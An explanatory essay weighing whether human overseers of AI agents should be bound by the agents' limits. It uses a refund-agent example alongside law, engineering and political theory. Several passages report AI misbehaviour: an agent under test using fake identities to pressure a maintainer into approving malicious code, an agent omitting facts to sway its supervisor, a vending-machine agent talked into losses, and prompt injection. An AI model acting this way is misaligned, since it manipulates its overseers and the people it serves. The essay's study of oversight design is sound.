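# Should human overseers be bound by the same rules as the AI agents they replace?

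## What an overseer can do, and which rules are in question

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that plans and carries out a task over several steps and can act on other systems, for example by searching a database, sending an email or making a payment. Companies that run agents set limits on what the agents may do. They also usually give a person, called an overseer, the authority to watch an agent and to stop, correct or replace it. The overseer acts through a control interface, which may be a console, an account or a command channel.

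Overseers can often do things that the agent may not, and sometimes that is the whole reason for having them. So a limit can stop applying when a person takes the agent's place. Whether it should stop applying depends on what the person is doing and what the limit was for.

### One agent, four buttons

Take an invented case. An online shop runs a customer-service agent that may refund up to $500 on any claim. A supervisor watches the agent on a screen with four buttons:

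1. Stop the agent.
2. Make a different refund from the one the agent proposes, still within $500.
3. Approve one refund of $2,000.
4. Raise the agent's limit to $2,000 for every later case.

A stop halts the agent and puts no other action in its place. The next two buttons are overrides. Each replaces or permits one particular action and leaves the standing rules unchanged. Suppose the agent offers $120 for a broken lamp and the supervisor makes it $300. The agent could have offered $300 itself, so the change is within its limit. The $2,000 refund exceeds the agent's $500 limit, but that limit still applies to the next customer who asks for $2,000.

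Raising the limit is a rule change, an act that alters what the agent may do in all later cases. If forty customers a week each claim $2,000, approving one claim costs the shop $2,000, while raising the limit could cost it up to $80,000 a week for claims the supervisor never looked at. The new limit also stays in force after the supervisor's shift ends, and quite possibly after the supervisor leaves the job.

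On a real screen, the difference between approving one action and changing a rule can be hard to see. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent that engineers at the Chinese company Tencent use. CodeBuddy asks for approval before it edits a file or runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Approval for edits lapses at the end of the session, but approval for a shell command is permanent for that project or command. A user who approves a shell command thinking the approval applies only once has therefore changed a rule. As a partial remedy, CodeBuddy can require fresh approval if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

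Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses an office coffee machine to distinguish interventions from reconfigurations. Turning a knob to get more water in one cup is an intervention. If the knob changes the amount permanently, that is a reconfiguration, and the next person can no longer count on the usual coffee. Herrmann also counts some changes that affect several future cases as interventions, provided that they expire. One example is holding back certain types of order until a supplier has updated its warranties. By that test, a $2,000 refund limit that lapses at midnight would be an intervention. But it seems closer to a temporary rule change, because until midnight the agent pays claims that no person has examined.

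### Stops that outlast their reason

Stopping a system is usually the most innocent thing an overseer can do, but a stop can last longer than intended. Herrmann's example is the brake assistant in trucks, which may brake against the driver's wishes when a car joins the motorway close in front. Some drivers therefore switch it off, and occasionally they forget to switch it on again. The assistant then stays off for the rest of the journey instead of a few seconds, which in practice is a rule change.

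Herrmann's alternative is an intervention button, which interrupts the assistant for a preset time. The assistant then comes back on and signals that it is running again. The system stays active in the background during the interruption. An emergency stop, by contrast, shuts the process down until someone restarts it. Because restarting is slow and costly, people tend to avoid the emergency button and let a bad process run, or they find a workaround. For the shop, pausing one conversation while the supervisor reads it would be an intervention. Shutting down the whole agent on a Saturday would leave every other customer with a good claim waiting.

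The supervisor might also take over, using the agent's own controls to answer customers for an afternoon. A takeover changes no standing rule, and each refund is still a single act. Whether the $500 limit still holds depends on where the engineers put it. IMDA's advice for controlling agents is to build limits into their tools where possible, instead of relying on instructions in the prompt. A limit that exists only in the prompt does not apply to a person who replaces the model, but a limit in the payment tool applies to anyone who uses the tool, unless the engineers have made an exception for staff.

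### What the agent's rules are for

"The same rules for people and agents" sounds like one demand. It turns into several once the agent's rules are sorted by purpose.

Some of the agent's rules restate general law. For example, the shop may have told its agent not to give smaller refunds to customers with foreign names. The law forbids the supervisor to do that too, and did so before the shop had an agent, so demanding the same rule for both adds nothing. The agent has the rule only because the law binds the company that runs it.

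Safety limits protect people from harm, whether an agent or its overseer acts. The shop's agent might have a rule that refunds go only to the card that paid for the purchase, so that a thief who gets into a customer's account cannot collect the money. A refund sent to a thief's card harms the customer equally whether software or a supervisor sent it, so the same limit can apply to both. Cases are harder when a person can find out something the agent cannot, for instance by telephoning a customer whose old card has expired.

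The $500 limit is most naturally read as a limit on delegated authority, meaning how much of the shop's money the agent may give away without asking. Shops set such limits for staff too. Holding everyone to the same rule then means that everyone must stay within their own limit, even though the limits differ. Approving $2,000 is ordinary work for a supervisor with a $5,000 limit, but a supervisor with a $1,000 limit would be breaking their own rule, though not one of the agent's.

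IMDA's rule of thumb for this kind of limit is that users should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than their own. A supervisor with a $1,000 limit therefore could not raise the agent's limit to $2,000. The rule does not settle whether supervisors may give an agent permissions equal to their own. Someone who may spend $5,000 on claims they have read does not obviously have the authority to let an agent spend $5,000 on claims that nobody has read.

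Other rules guard against failings that are peculiar to AI, or at least much more common in it. A typical rule is that the agent must not follow instructions inside a customer's message, because attackers plant such instructions to hijack agents (prompt injection). Agents can also be surprisingly easy to persuade. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts when employees prompted it to. A later version, at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

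Applying such precautions word for word to a supervisor would make little sense, because the supervisor's job is to read customers' messages and act on reasonable requests. But people have their own weaknesses. IMDA names two that matter here, alert fatigue and automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a system too much, especially when it has worked well before. It therefore suggests different precautions for reviewers. Organisations can track how often reviewers reject or modify the agent's actions and how quickly they respond, look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's, and require a written justification for high-risk approvals. Treating supervisors and agents equally here means taking the same care with both, though the rules for each may be worded entirely differently.

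Much of the trouble starts because one limit can serve either of two purposes, and a supervisor who sees only "$500" on the screen cannot tell which. The shop's managers may have chosen $500 because they would trust no junior employee with more, in which case the supervisor's own spending limit replaces it. Or they may have feared that customers would talk the agent into absurd refunds. That reason is much weaker when a person decides, though it still has some force because fraudsters can persuade people too.

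### What the EU AI Act and the Singapore Consensus require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in any particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

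That list covers the shop's stop button and both override buttons, since a refusal to pay $2,000 is also an output. It doesn't cover the fourth button, which raises the limit for later cases.

Article 14 also contains little about what overseers may not do. Its one firm check on them concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The requirement is a form of dual authorization, in which two people must approve an action before it takes effect, but the provision requires it only for acting on a match, not for rejecting one.

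The Act's preamble goes a little further. *Recital 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which explains Article 14, calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" where appropriate, but does not specify whether the human operator may override them. It also calls for overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority, without specifying how far that authority extends.

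The shop's agent would probably fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, meaning certain regulated products and their safety components, and uses in eight listed areas such as education and the administration of justice. They cite an expert study in which nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI could not be conclusively classified as high-risk or not. Providers of high-risk systems must design for oversight and tell deployers how to carry it out. Deployers must assign competent people and monitor the system, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty for them to put the provider's oversight measures into practice.

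The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (8 July 2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for those that fall under product legislation. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* calls these stand-alone systems and systems embedded in products. Lawmakers said they moved the dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The duty applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

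A conference in Singapore in May 2026 produced a principle written specifically for agents, called interruptibility. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define it in the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors. It means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. They want developers to put those means outside the agent's reasoning process and to give operators a graduated set of responses, from slowing the agent down, through pausing and isolating it, to shutting it off. Reversal is the most demanding requirement. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that rolling a system back requires a safe earlier state to return to, and an agent that takes irreversible actions may leave none. For example, rolling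 back the system does not recover a refund that a customer has already spent.

The interruptibility principle protects the overseer's power against the agent. Its closest thing to a limit on the overseer is its advice that deployers set thresholds for intervening in proportion to how serious the problem is. Herrmann goes further and would allow a system to end a human intervention that might lead to danger. The two ideas conflict if the agent itself judges what is dangerous. They are compatible if a separate mechanism, which the agent cannot influence, makes that judgment.

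Bengio and colleagues propose, under a separate principle on human oversight, that developers use data on an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to loosen its limits by requiring fewer approvals. A single customer's good claim to $2,000 is not data of that kind, even though paying the customer may be right.

Neither text gives much help to a supervisor deciding whether to press the $2,000 button, and there are three positions on what the supervisor may do. The first is that the same rules should bind everyone, so a person who takes over from the agent also takes on its limits. The second would let the overseer act freely at the time but be held accountable afterwards, much as break-glass access lets a user get emergency access without prior approval on condition that someone reviews it later. The third would let the overseer exceed the agent's limits in the case at hand, but not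 change those limits for later cases.

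## The case for holding people to the agent's rules

People who want the same rules for everyone start from cases like a refund sent to a thief's card, which costs the customer the same whether the agent or a supervisor sends it. The most defensible version of their position is that a limit on an act should apply no matter who performs it, unless someone can explain why a different actor makes the act safer. This does not require a supervisor to behave like software. On this view, an overseer who thinks the limit is wrong should get it changed, and follow it in the meantime.

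### Orders that an agent should refuse

The clearest cases come from general law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law should require AI agents in high-stakes work to refuse illegal acts, even when their principal (the person they act for) orders them. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would probably harm the principal. The proposal mainly covers central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and may let agents take some legal risks. They think the case for it is strongest where agents exercise government power.

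The case draws partly on agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. An employee has no duty to carry out an unlawful instruction and remains personally liable for doing so. A principal can generally authorise only what the principal could lawfully do, so a manager who orders an unlawful act has no authority to permit it.

For the person who gives the order, this matters most when punishment is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president who tells a team of military AI agents to assassinate an election rival. They point out that the order would be unlawful even if the courts held the president immune from prosecution. Immunity would remove the penalty but not the law against the act, so agents that followed the law would refuse, whatever a court might rule years later.

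The proposal does much less about a person who performs the act directly. In another example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to cut off a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner loses their eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person, the state is immune and the medical staff were deceived. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that only law-following agents should hold such posts.

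But a law-following AI warden would protect the prisoner only until a human official took over its controls and typed the order. The official would be breaking the law, and the prisoner could sue, but damages would not restore the prisoner's eyesight. If the delay of a lawsuit is a reason to build the limit into the agent, it is also a reason to build it into the prison's pharmacy system, where it would apply to officials too. That goes beyond the proposal, but it fits a distinction that O'Keefe and colleagues take from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, between laws that threaten punishment and designs that make the unwanted act difficult. The standard example of such a design is a speed bump, which slows every driver even when no police officer is there.

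### Overriding a car that keeps to the law

Much of the argument about overrides concerns emergencies, when the usual rules can get in the way of help. *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) discusses whether passengers should be able to override a self-driving car. Passengers who see people trapped in a burning vehicle need to stop and help, and someone on the way to hospital may want to exceed the speed limit. But drunk or furious drivers would use the same override, and cars that coordinate their movements would lose some of the added safety if individuals could drop out whenever they liked.

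They generally lean against equal rules. They argue that free societies rarely stop people from modifying tools they own and operate, except when the modification would cause great harm, and that the law otherwise mostly punishes abuse afterwards. They then suggest a compromise in which a program assesses each override and can overrule some. Passengers could take control of a car at will, but if one drove dangerously, the car would steer to the side of the road and stop.

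A footnote at the end of the article distinguishes more sharply between using a machine and switching it off. Anyone who takes over the driving stays subject to the car's monitoring program, but anyone who objects can let the car idle or stop using it. This is sensible for cars because a parked car rarely endangers anyone.

The hospital trip is a harder case. A monitoring program would have to tell a medical emergency from an ordinary hurry, within seconds and from inside the car. Etzioni and Etzioni conceded in 2016 that programs might not yet be capable of this sort of judgment. A supporter of equal rules could instead write the emergency into the rule itself, so that car and driver may both speed to a hospital and the driver needs no special exemption. This seems right in principle, but passengers could trigger any exception available to the car by lying, and one who is late for a flight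 would have an incentive to claim chest pains.

### The speed and reach of the controls

The argument so far has concerned acts that are equally bad whoever does them, but other limits exist because of what the controls can do. A supervisor who types refunds one at a time can make only so many bad ones in an afternoon. If the same supervisor has a command that refunds every order matching a search, entering one wrong date could refund a month's sales. If the shop limits how fast its agent may use that command, it has the same reason to limit anyone else who uses it.

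Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had an accident of this kind on 28 February 2017. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), engineers were investigating why the billing system for S3, its storage service, was slow. At 9:37 in the morning, an authorised member of the team, following an established playbook, ran a command to take a small number of servers out of service. One of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed more servers than intended. The index that records where every object in the region is stored and the system that allocates space for new objects both depended on those servers. Both needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 was back to normal at 1:54 in the afternoon. For the first two hours, AWS could not update individual entries on its public status page because the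 page's control console relied on S3.

The operator had permission, a procedure and apparently no bad intent, so stricter vetting of staff would have made no difference. AWS changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to block any removal that would leave a subsystem below its minimum capacity, and it described no exemption for experienced engineers. It also began checking its other operational tools for similar safeguards.

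The accident also shows a weakness in the distinction between using a machine and switching it off. Taking servers out of service is closer to stopping a system than to taking it over, yet it caused the damage. When other people depend on a system, the freedom to halt it needs limits too, or at least a floor on capacity like the one AWS added.

*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes Google's general rule for changes to production, the systems that serve real users. Every change must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an audited break-glass procedure. The checks can block an attempt to stop a service that still has user traffic, or to reboot a significant share of the machines at once. Rate limits confine the immediate damage from a bad change to part of the system. Engineers who need to alter a service or look at user data go through an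 intermediary program called a safe proxy, which records who did what and why and can hold a request until a colleague approves it.

Careful engineers may find this insulting, and Czapiński and Wolafka answer them with arithmetic. They assume 14 people in each on-call team, so 100 services need 1,400 people. Suppose each person has a 0.1 percent chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one among *n* people is

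1 − 0.999ⁿ

which comes to just under 1.4 percent for a single team and just over 75 percent for all 1,400. Nobody has become any less careful. There are simply more people with dangerous access.

The 0.1 percent is an illustrative assumption, and Google's evidence from real outages is more modest. Czapiński and Wolafka report that engineers analysed a sample of outage reports and estimated that the rule could have prevented or mitigated about 13 percent of the outages in scope. The estimated savings were still significantly higher than the cost of adopting the rule.

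This system treats people and programs differently. An engineer may have to wait for a colleague's approval where automation needs only to pass the safety checks. Czapiński and Wolafka defend the difference by arguing that a faulty program needs fixing only once, whereas people join and leave a team all the time. Their argument is good for conventional software but weaker for an agent built on a language model, which may handle the same request differently from one day to the next.

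Industrial robots are an older and stranger example, because a robot usually has to move more slowly under a person's control than on its own. To teach a robot a task, a worker often stands within its reach and steers it with a handheld control called a teach pendant. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, gives a maximum speed of 250 millimetres (10 inches) per second in this manual mode. At that speed the arm takes four seconds to travel a metre, which usually leaves the worker time to step back. The worker must also hold a three-position switch in the middle, and the robot stops if the switch leaves that position.

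Human error is part of the reason. Workers press the wrong control, or try to move the robot arm left and see it go right because they are facing it from another side. Some safeguards that protect people in automatic mode may also be inactive. OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during programming, testing and maintenance, not in normal operation.

The speed limit dates back to at least 1987, when OSHA (1987) described it as a recommendation of the American standard. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists reduced speed as a mandatory safety function in the 2025 international standard, with the same ceiling of 250 millimetres per second. The European Union formally recognised that standard under its machinery law in September 2026. But the standard also has requirements for a manual high-speed mode, according to the American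 National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, and workers can lock a selector in position to keep the modes separate.

Robot safety therefore supports binding the person, but not to the same rule as the machine. The worker gets a tighter limit than the machine because the worker is standing next to it, and a supervisor in an office is in no danger from a refund tool. The handover method does carry over to AI agents. When some of a robot's automatic safeguards turn off, a set of manual ones turns on. An agent whose limits exist only in its prompt has no manual safeguards to turn on when a person takes over.

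### An exemption worth attacking

Exempting people from the agent's limits also gives others a reason to manipulate them. If a supervisor at the shop can approve refunds above $500, a fraudster has a reason to flatter, rush or threaten the supervisor, and so does an agent that cannot finish its task within its limits. There is little point in trying if nobody can pay more than $500 through the refund tool. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an agent under test that used fake identities to pressure the human maintainer of a software project to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

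Refusing a bad request once is not enough if an attacker can easily try again. Suppose a supervisor gives in to one bad request in 200, which would be a rather good record. By the same formula as Google's, 200 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be well below 63 percent or above it. A supervisor who sees through the first attempt may be suspicious of the next fifty, but an attacker may learn from each failure. A ceiling in the payment tool would block any larger sum even if the supervisor gave in.

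An agent can also influence its supervisor without obvious pressure. It often writes the summary the supervisor uses to make a decision, and leaving out one awkward fact may sway that decision more than any threat. At the other extreme, O'Keefe and colleagues fear that AI henchmen might bribe or intimidate officials, judges and jurors. An outsider with stolen credentials may not need to persuade anyone, since an attacker with an engineer's login can do everything the engineer was allowed to do. Czapiński and Wolafka count stolen credentials among the dangers their rule addresses.

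This is probably the best argument for equal rules, because it works even if every overseer is honest and competent. Equal rules only move the pressure to whoever can raise the ceiling, though. The shop still gains if those people are few and don't have to decide while an angry customer waits on the line, but not if the supervisor can change the ceiling on the settings page.

The protection also delays honest customers. Someone with a valid claim to $2,000 now has to wait for a process designed to guard against fraud.

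### The people nobody measures

David Hardoon, a former chief data officer of Singapore's central bank, argues in *The 'human exception' in AI governance* (Computer Weekly, 2026) that nearly every framework treats the AI agent as the source of risk and the human as a trustworthy observer. His example is a call centre. Organisations demand full transcripts of an AI voice agent's calls, real-time alerts when its behaviour drifts, and a kill switch. They monitor the human operators who take the same calls largely through occasional samples and a supervisor's opinion. If the AI hands the operators too many difficult calls and they become tired and inconsistent, managers treat that as a minor operational problem.

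Hardoon wants governance to be "entity agnostic", judging every decision-maker by the same measurable properties. Organisations would apply to people the monitoring and risk scores they now require for AI, along with bias audits, limits on authority and real-time fatigue checks like the drowsiness alerts in cars. Insurers and regulators would price human risk and AI risk in the same way. He expects employees and unions to resist, executives to worry about morale, and regulators to be reluctant to reopen labour law.

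The essay gives no figures, and "nearly every" looks too strong now that Singapore's own guidance for agents recommends tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they reject an agent's proposals. The call-centre comparison is still fair. If the shop can replay every conversation its agent had but keeps no record of why a supervisor paid $2,000, it will find the agent's mistakes but miss the supervisor's, and may then conclude that the supervisor makes fewer.

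Measuring people is different from limiting them, however. A shop could log every keystroke and still let supervisors refund whatever they liked. Someone who would rather give overseers discretion and hold them to account later needs those logs at least as much as Hardoon does, so most of his essay supports either position. Only the limits on authority are specific to holding overseers to the agent's rules. Constant surveillance can also make people less willing to stay in the job, which isn't a concern with voice agents.

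### Rules written for machines

Many of an agent's rules exist only because of AI's failings, or because AI can do things that people can't. Holding a supervisor to those rules looks absurd. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) lists some abilities that agents might soon have, such as copying themselves and delegating work to the copies, erasing their own memory, and dealing with hundreds of people at once. O'Keefe expects society to need some laws that apply only to AI, and notes that a human could not violate them. The shop's rule against following instructions in customers' messages is of the same kind.

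Defenders of equal rules can reply that they never meant to hold people to precautions against AI's own failings. They can sort the agent's rules by purpose and drop those precautions when a person takes over. The rules that concern general law, safety, and delegated authority still apply, with each person keeping to their own spending limit.

I think this reply mostly works, but the sorting is less tidy than it sounds.

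A person at the agent's console gains some of the abilities on O'Keefe's list, such as writing to hundreds of customers at once with the agent's messaging tool. A shop may have introduced a cap of 50 messages an hour as a precaution against runaway software, but without the cap, a supervisor with a bad template could send 500 wrong messages just as the agent could. Whether a rule should apply to the supervisor therefore depends much more on whether the danger remains once a person is in charge than on whom the rule was written for.

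It also matters when someone decides which rules apply to people. A supervisor with an impatient customer on the line has a motive to decide that an awkward rule is meant only for machines. Robot designers decide beforehand which safeguards apply in each mode, and the worker only selects the mode. The shop could similarly mark each limit in advance as applying to the agent alone or to everyone who uses the tool.

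Some limits would be hard to mark. The $500 ceiling has two possible purposes, and the manager who chose it may have left. People who favor equal rules would hold the supervisor to such a limit until someone had worked out what it was for, while their opponents would let the supervisor exceed it in the meantime. Much of the practical disagreement is about this default, and the answer probably depends on whether the shop could undo a mistake.

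Even a well-marked rule can meet a case that its author did not foresee. Suppose a customer's old card has expired, and the supervisor has thoroughly checked the customer's identity by telephone and confirmed the new card with the bank. The rule that refunds go only to the original card exists to prevent theft, and nobody is stealing in this case. Under equal rules, the supervisor still cannot issue the refund until someone with the authority to amend the rule has done so. If that takes an hour, the customer is annoyed. But if the customer needs the money for a hotel room on Saturday night and nobody can amend the rule before Monday, the delay does real harm without protecting anyone.

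## The case for a free hand in the moment and a reckoning afterwards

Someone who favors a free hand would say that when the customer with the expired card needs a hotel room on Saturday night, the supervisor should pay for it then and explain the decision on Monday.

The argument for that advice is that whoever wrote the card rule had ordinary cases in mind and could not have listed every case in which it would do harm. The shop employs a supervisor partly to handle the cases its rules missed. But a supervisor who must follow the failing rule can only stop the agent or repeat its refusal more kindly, and neither helps the customer. The supervisor therefore needs the power to break the rule in that case. Since people can misuse this power, someone else should review each use afterwards, and the supervisor should answer for it.

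Two of these steps are open to doubt. Rules certainly miss some cases, but overseers may not be able to tell which ones, and only studies of real overrides can show how well they do. Overseers also may not all be there to deal with the cases the rules missed.

### What the overseer is there to do

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles a person may have in an automated decision. It warns of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume the pair will combine the strengths of both. The pair may instead combine the weaknesses, or develop new ones.

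The case for a free hand fits some of these roles much better than others. It fits what Crootof and colleagues call situational correction, in which a person adjusts a result that would be right in most cases but is wrong in this one, as with the hotel customer. It also fits the resilience role, in which a person keeps things going or shuts them down when the system fails. Ordinary error correction needs much less freedom. A supervisor who changes a $120 refund to $300 is doing what the agent should have done, within the agent's own limit. An overseer who provides friction, by slowing an automated process down, needs the power to hold or refuse a payment but not to make a larger one.

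Other roles need no extra power, such as giving customers a human being to deal with, lending the decision legitimacy, or simply preserving a job. The accountability role poses the biggest problem for the free-hand position. If the shop installed a supervisor mainly to have someone to blame, a reckoning afterwards would fall on a person who never had much control. Crootof and colleagues call such a person a "liability sponge."

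They advise policymakers to decide what purpose a human in the loop would serve before requiring one. A shop that did this might find that its daytime supervisors are there to add friction and its lone night supervisor to provide resilience, and that only the night supervisor needs much of a free hand. They define a human in the loop as someone involved in "a single, particular algorithmic decision". Approving one $2,000 refund fits that definition, but raising the refund limit for every later customer does not.

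### Breaking the law openly

The classic defense of discretion is in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke thinks that strictly observing the law can do harm, as when it forbids pulling down an innocent neighbor's house to stop a fire from spreading. Someone who breaks the law in such a case may deserve "reward and pardon".

Locke gives rulers a general power he calls prerogative, to serve the public as they judge best where the law gives no instructions, "and sometimes even against it". He argues that legislatures are often not sitting, are too large to act quickly, and cannot foresee every accident. But he also holds that the people may limit prerogative by law. If parliament later passed a law on when officials may demolish houses, that decision would no longer be left to the ruler's discretion.

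The reckoning is the weak part of Locke's account. He says that when a ruler controls whether the legislature meets, no judge on earth can decide whether the ruler has used prerogative well. The people can only "appeal to heaven", which in practice could mean rebellion. He also warns that good rulers can be the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors cite their acts as precedents. A shop faces a smaller version of this problem. If a trusted supervisor has wisely ignored the card rule thirty times, managers will find it hard to object when a careless one ignores it too.

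In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross proposes an extra-legal measures model, under which public officials may act outside the law when they believe this is necessary to protect the public from a calamity, provided they openly admit what they did. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify the act or hold the official responsible for it.

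Gross prefers an open breach of the law to a generous reading of it because such readings tend to outlast the emergency. Courts treat their crisis decisions as precedents, people get used to the new powers, and governments facing the next crisis seek even broader ones. An official who admits to breaking the law leaves it unchanged. The official also takes a risk, since nobody has promised to ratify the breach, and Gross expects this uncertainty to discourage breaches that are merely convenient.

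At the shop, a supervisor who breaks the rule openly pays the hotel customer and writes that night, "I sent this refund to a different card, against the rule, for these reasons." The supervisor could instead enter the new card as the original one so that the software accepts the payment. The customer gets the same money either way, but the false entry hides the breach, so the manager can't ratify it and the shop doesn't learn that its rule has a gap.

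Gross's model works less well when the people who ratify a breach are the ones who gained from it. A frightened majority may forgive an official who has mistreated a small minority. In the shop, the manager who reviews a breach works for the company, and so may readily excuse one that saves the company money at a customer's expense. The reviewer therefore needs some independence from both the supervisor and the people who benefited.

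Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, doubt that law can do much to restrain an executive in a crisis. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that legislatures and courts know less than the executive and act later, so they grant it broad powers and then defer to how it uses them. On their account, the main restraints on a president are political, including elections, public opinion and the need for credibility, so strict emergency laws would offer less protection than they seem to.

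This argument is serious for presidents, who command armies and police forces, but much weaker for an overseer who works through software. A supervisor may be as convinced as any president that the rule should be broken, but a payment tool with a hard limit will still reject a $2,000 refund. Engineers can bind an overseer in a way that legislators can't bind a president. Defenders of a free hand have to show that engineers shouldn't do so, at least for some limits.

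### Permission to depart from the rules

Gross's officials act first and hope for forgiveness. In some dangerous occupations, regulators have instead written the permission into the rules. US pilots have it in the eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (the eCFR is the online code of US federal regulations). Operators of US nuclear plants have it in the NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, issued by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Ships have Rule 2(b) of the international collision regulations, which *COLREG* (2026) reprints. The conditions differ considerably:

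| | Pilots: 14 CFR 91.3 | Nuclear operators: 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | Ships: Rule 2(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action" | An emergency in which action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety" and no adequate or equivalent action within the license "is immediately apparent" | Special circumstances that make a departure "necessary to avoid immediate danger" |
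| Scope | "any rule of this part", but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency" | "reasonable action" that departs from a license condition or technical specification | Any of the collision regulations |
| Approval | None, because the pilot is "the final authority" | A licensed senior operator, at minimum, before the act | None |
| Report | A written report if the regulator asks for one | To the NRC within one hour for a departure from technical specifications | None in Rule 2 |

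The nuclear rule came out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Until then, as NRC (1982) explained when it proposed the change, the regulations allowed no departure from a license under any conditions. During the accident, operators needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks that can inject water into the reactor, to keep nitrogen out of the core. The plant's technical specifications, the detailed operating limits attached to its license, prohibited this while the reactor was still at substantial pressure, because nobody had foreseen the need. NRC also noted that a routine equipment test might fall due during an emergency and distract the crew or take equipment they needed out of service.

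An earlier review of the accident had recommended that operators get the agreement of the most senior NRC official available before departing from a license. NRC rejected this because such agreement would amount to amending the license without the proper procedure, would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator, and might come from an official who was not qualified to give it. The emergency permission does not apply if there is time to amend the license properly.

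None of the three permissions lets the person who uses it rewrite the rule. The nuclear operator's departure leaves the technical specification in force for the next shift. US pilots may depart from an air traffic control clearance on their own for as long as an emergency requires, but they must tell the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance from them, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots, *AIM* (2015).

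The nuclear permission is also narrow. According to the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, the emergency permission doesn't cover cases where a plant would have to shut down to satisfy a specification even though the shutdown would not make anyone safer. The plant has to ask the regulator not to enforce the rule. By that standard, breaking the card rule might be justified for a customer stranded without a hotel, but not for one who is merely angry.

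Deciding who should approve a departure has proved harder. When the NRC proposed its rule, Commissioner Victor Gilinsky argued that a senior operator should decide, because ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the basis and importance of the specifications. The rule made a senior operator's approval the minimum. But the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a notice of proposed guidance, explained that the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available. These staff need neither an operator's license nor the agreement of anyone who holds one, so a manager who does not know what a limit is for can overrule an operator who does.

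Regulators still support the idea. The NRC's newer licensing framework repeats the emergency permission almost word for word, as the eCFR shows. At sea, Rule 2(b) has barely changed since 1864, according to Jim Austin's *General Prudential Rule (ColRegs/ Inland 2(b)*.

Such permissions have been used for a long time, which is decent evidence that they are workable, but that evidence comes from unusual settings. Pilots and captains are aboard the craft they command, so they have a strong reason not to take foolish risks with it, and they have spent years learning their trade. The shop's supervisor may have started last month and faces no physical danger from a bad refund decision.

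### How often nobody stops an AI system

Supporters of a free hand fear that people will stand by because they lack the authority to act. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined how often that happens when AI systems cause harm, using 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms. Perez used 80 incidents to develop the coding scheme and had two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, independently code the other 1,400. AI was incidental to the harm in 187 of these, which left 1,213.

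Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80 percent. A later apology, patch or lawsuit did not count as a stop, nor did withdrawing the system once the harm was complete. Among the 241 cases where the system was stopped, companies chose to stop it in 76, government agencies ordered it in 58 and courts ordered it in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34 cases, and a technical cutoff inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

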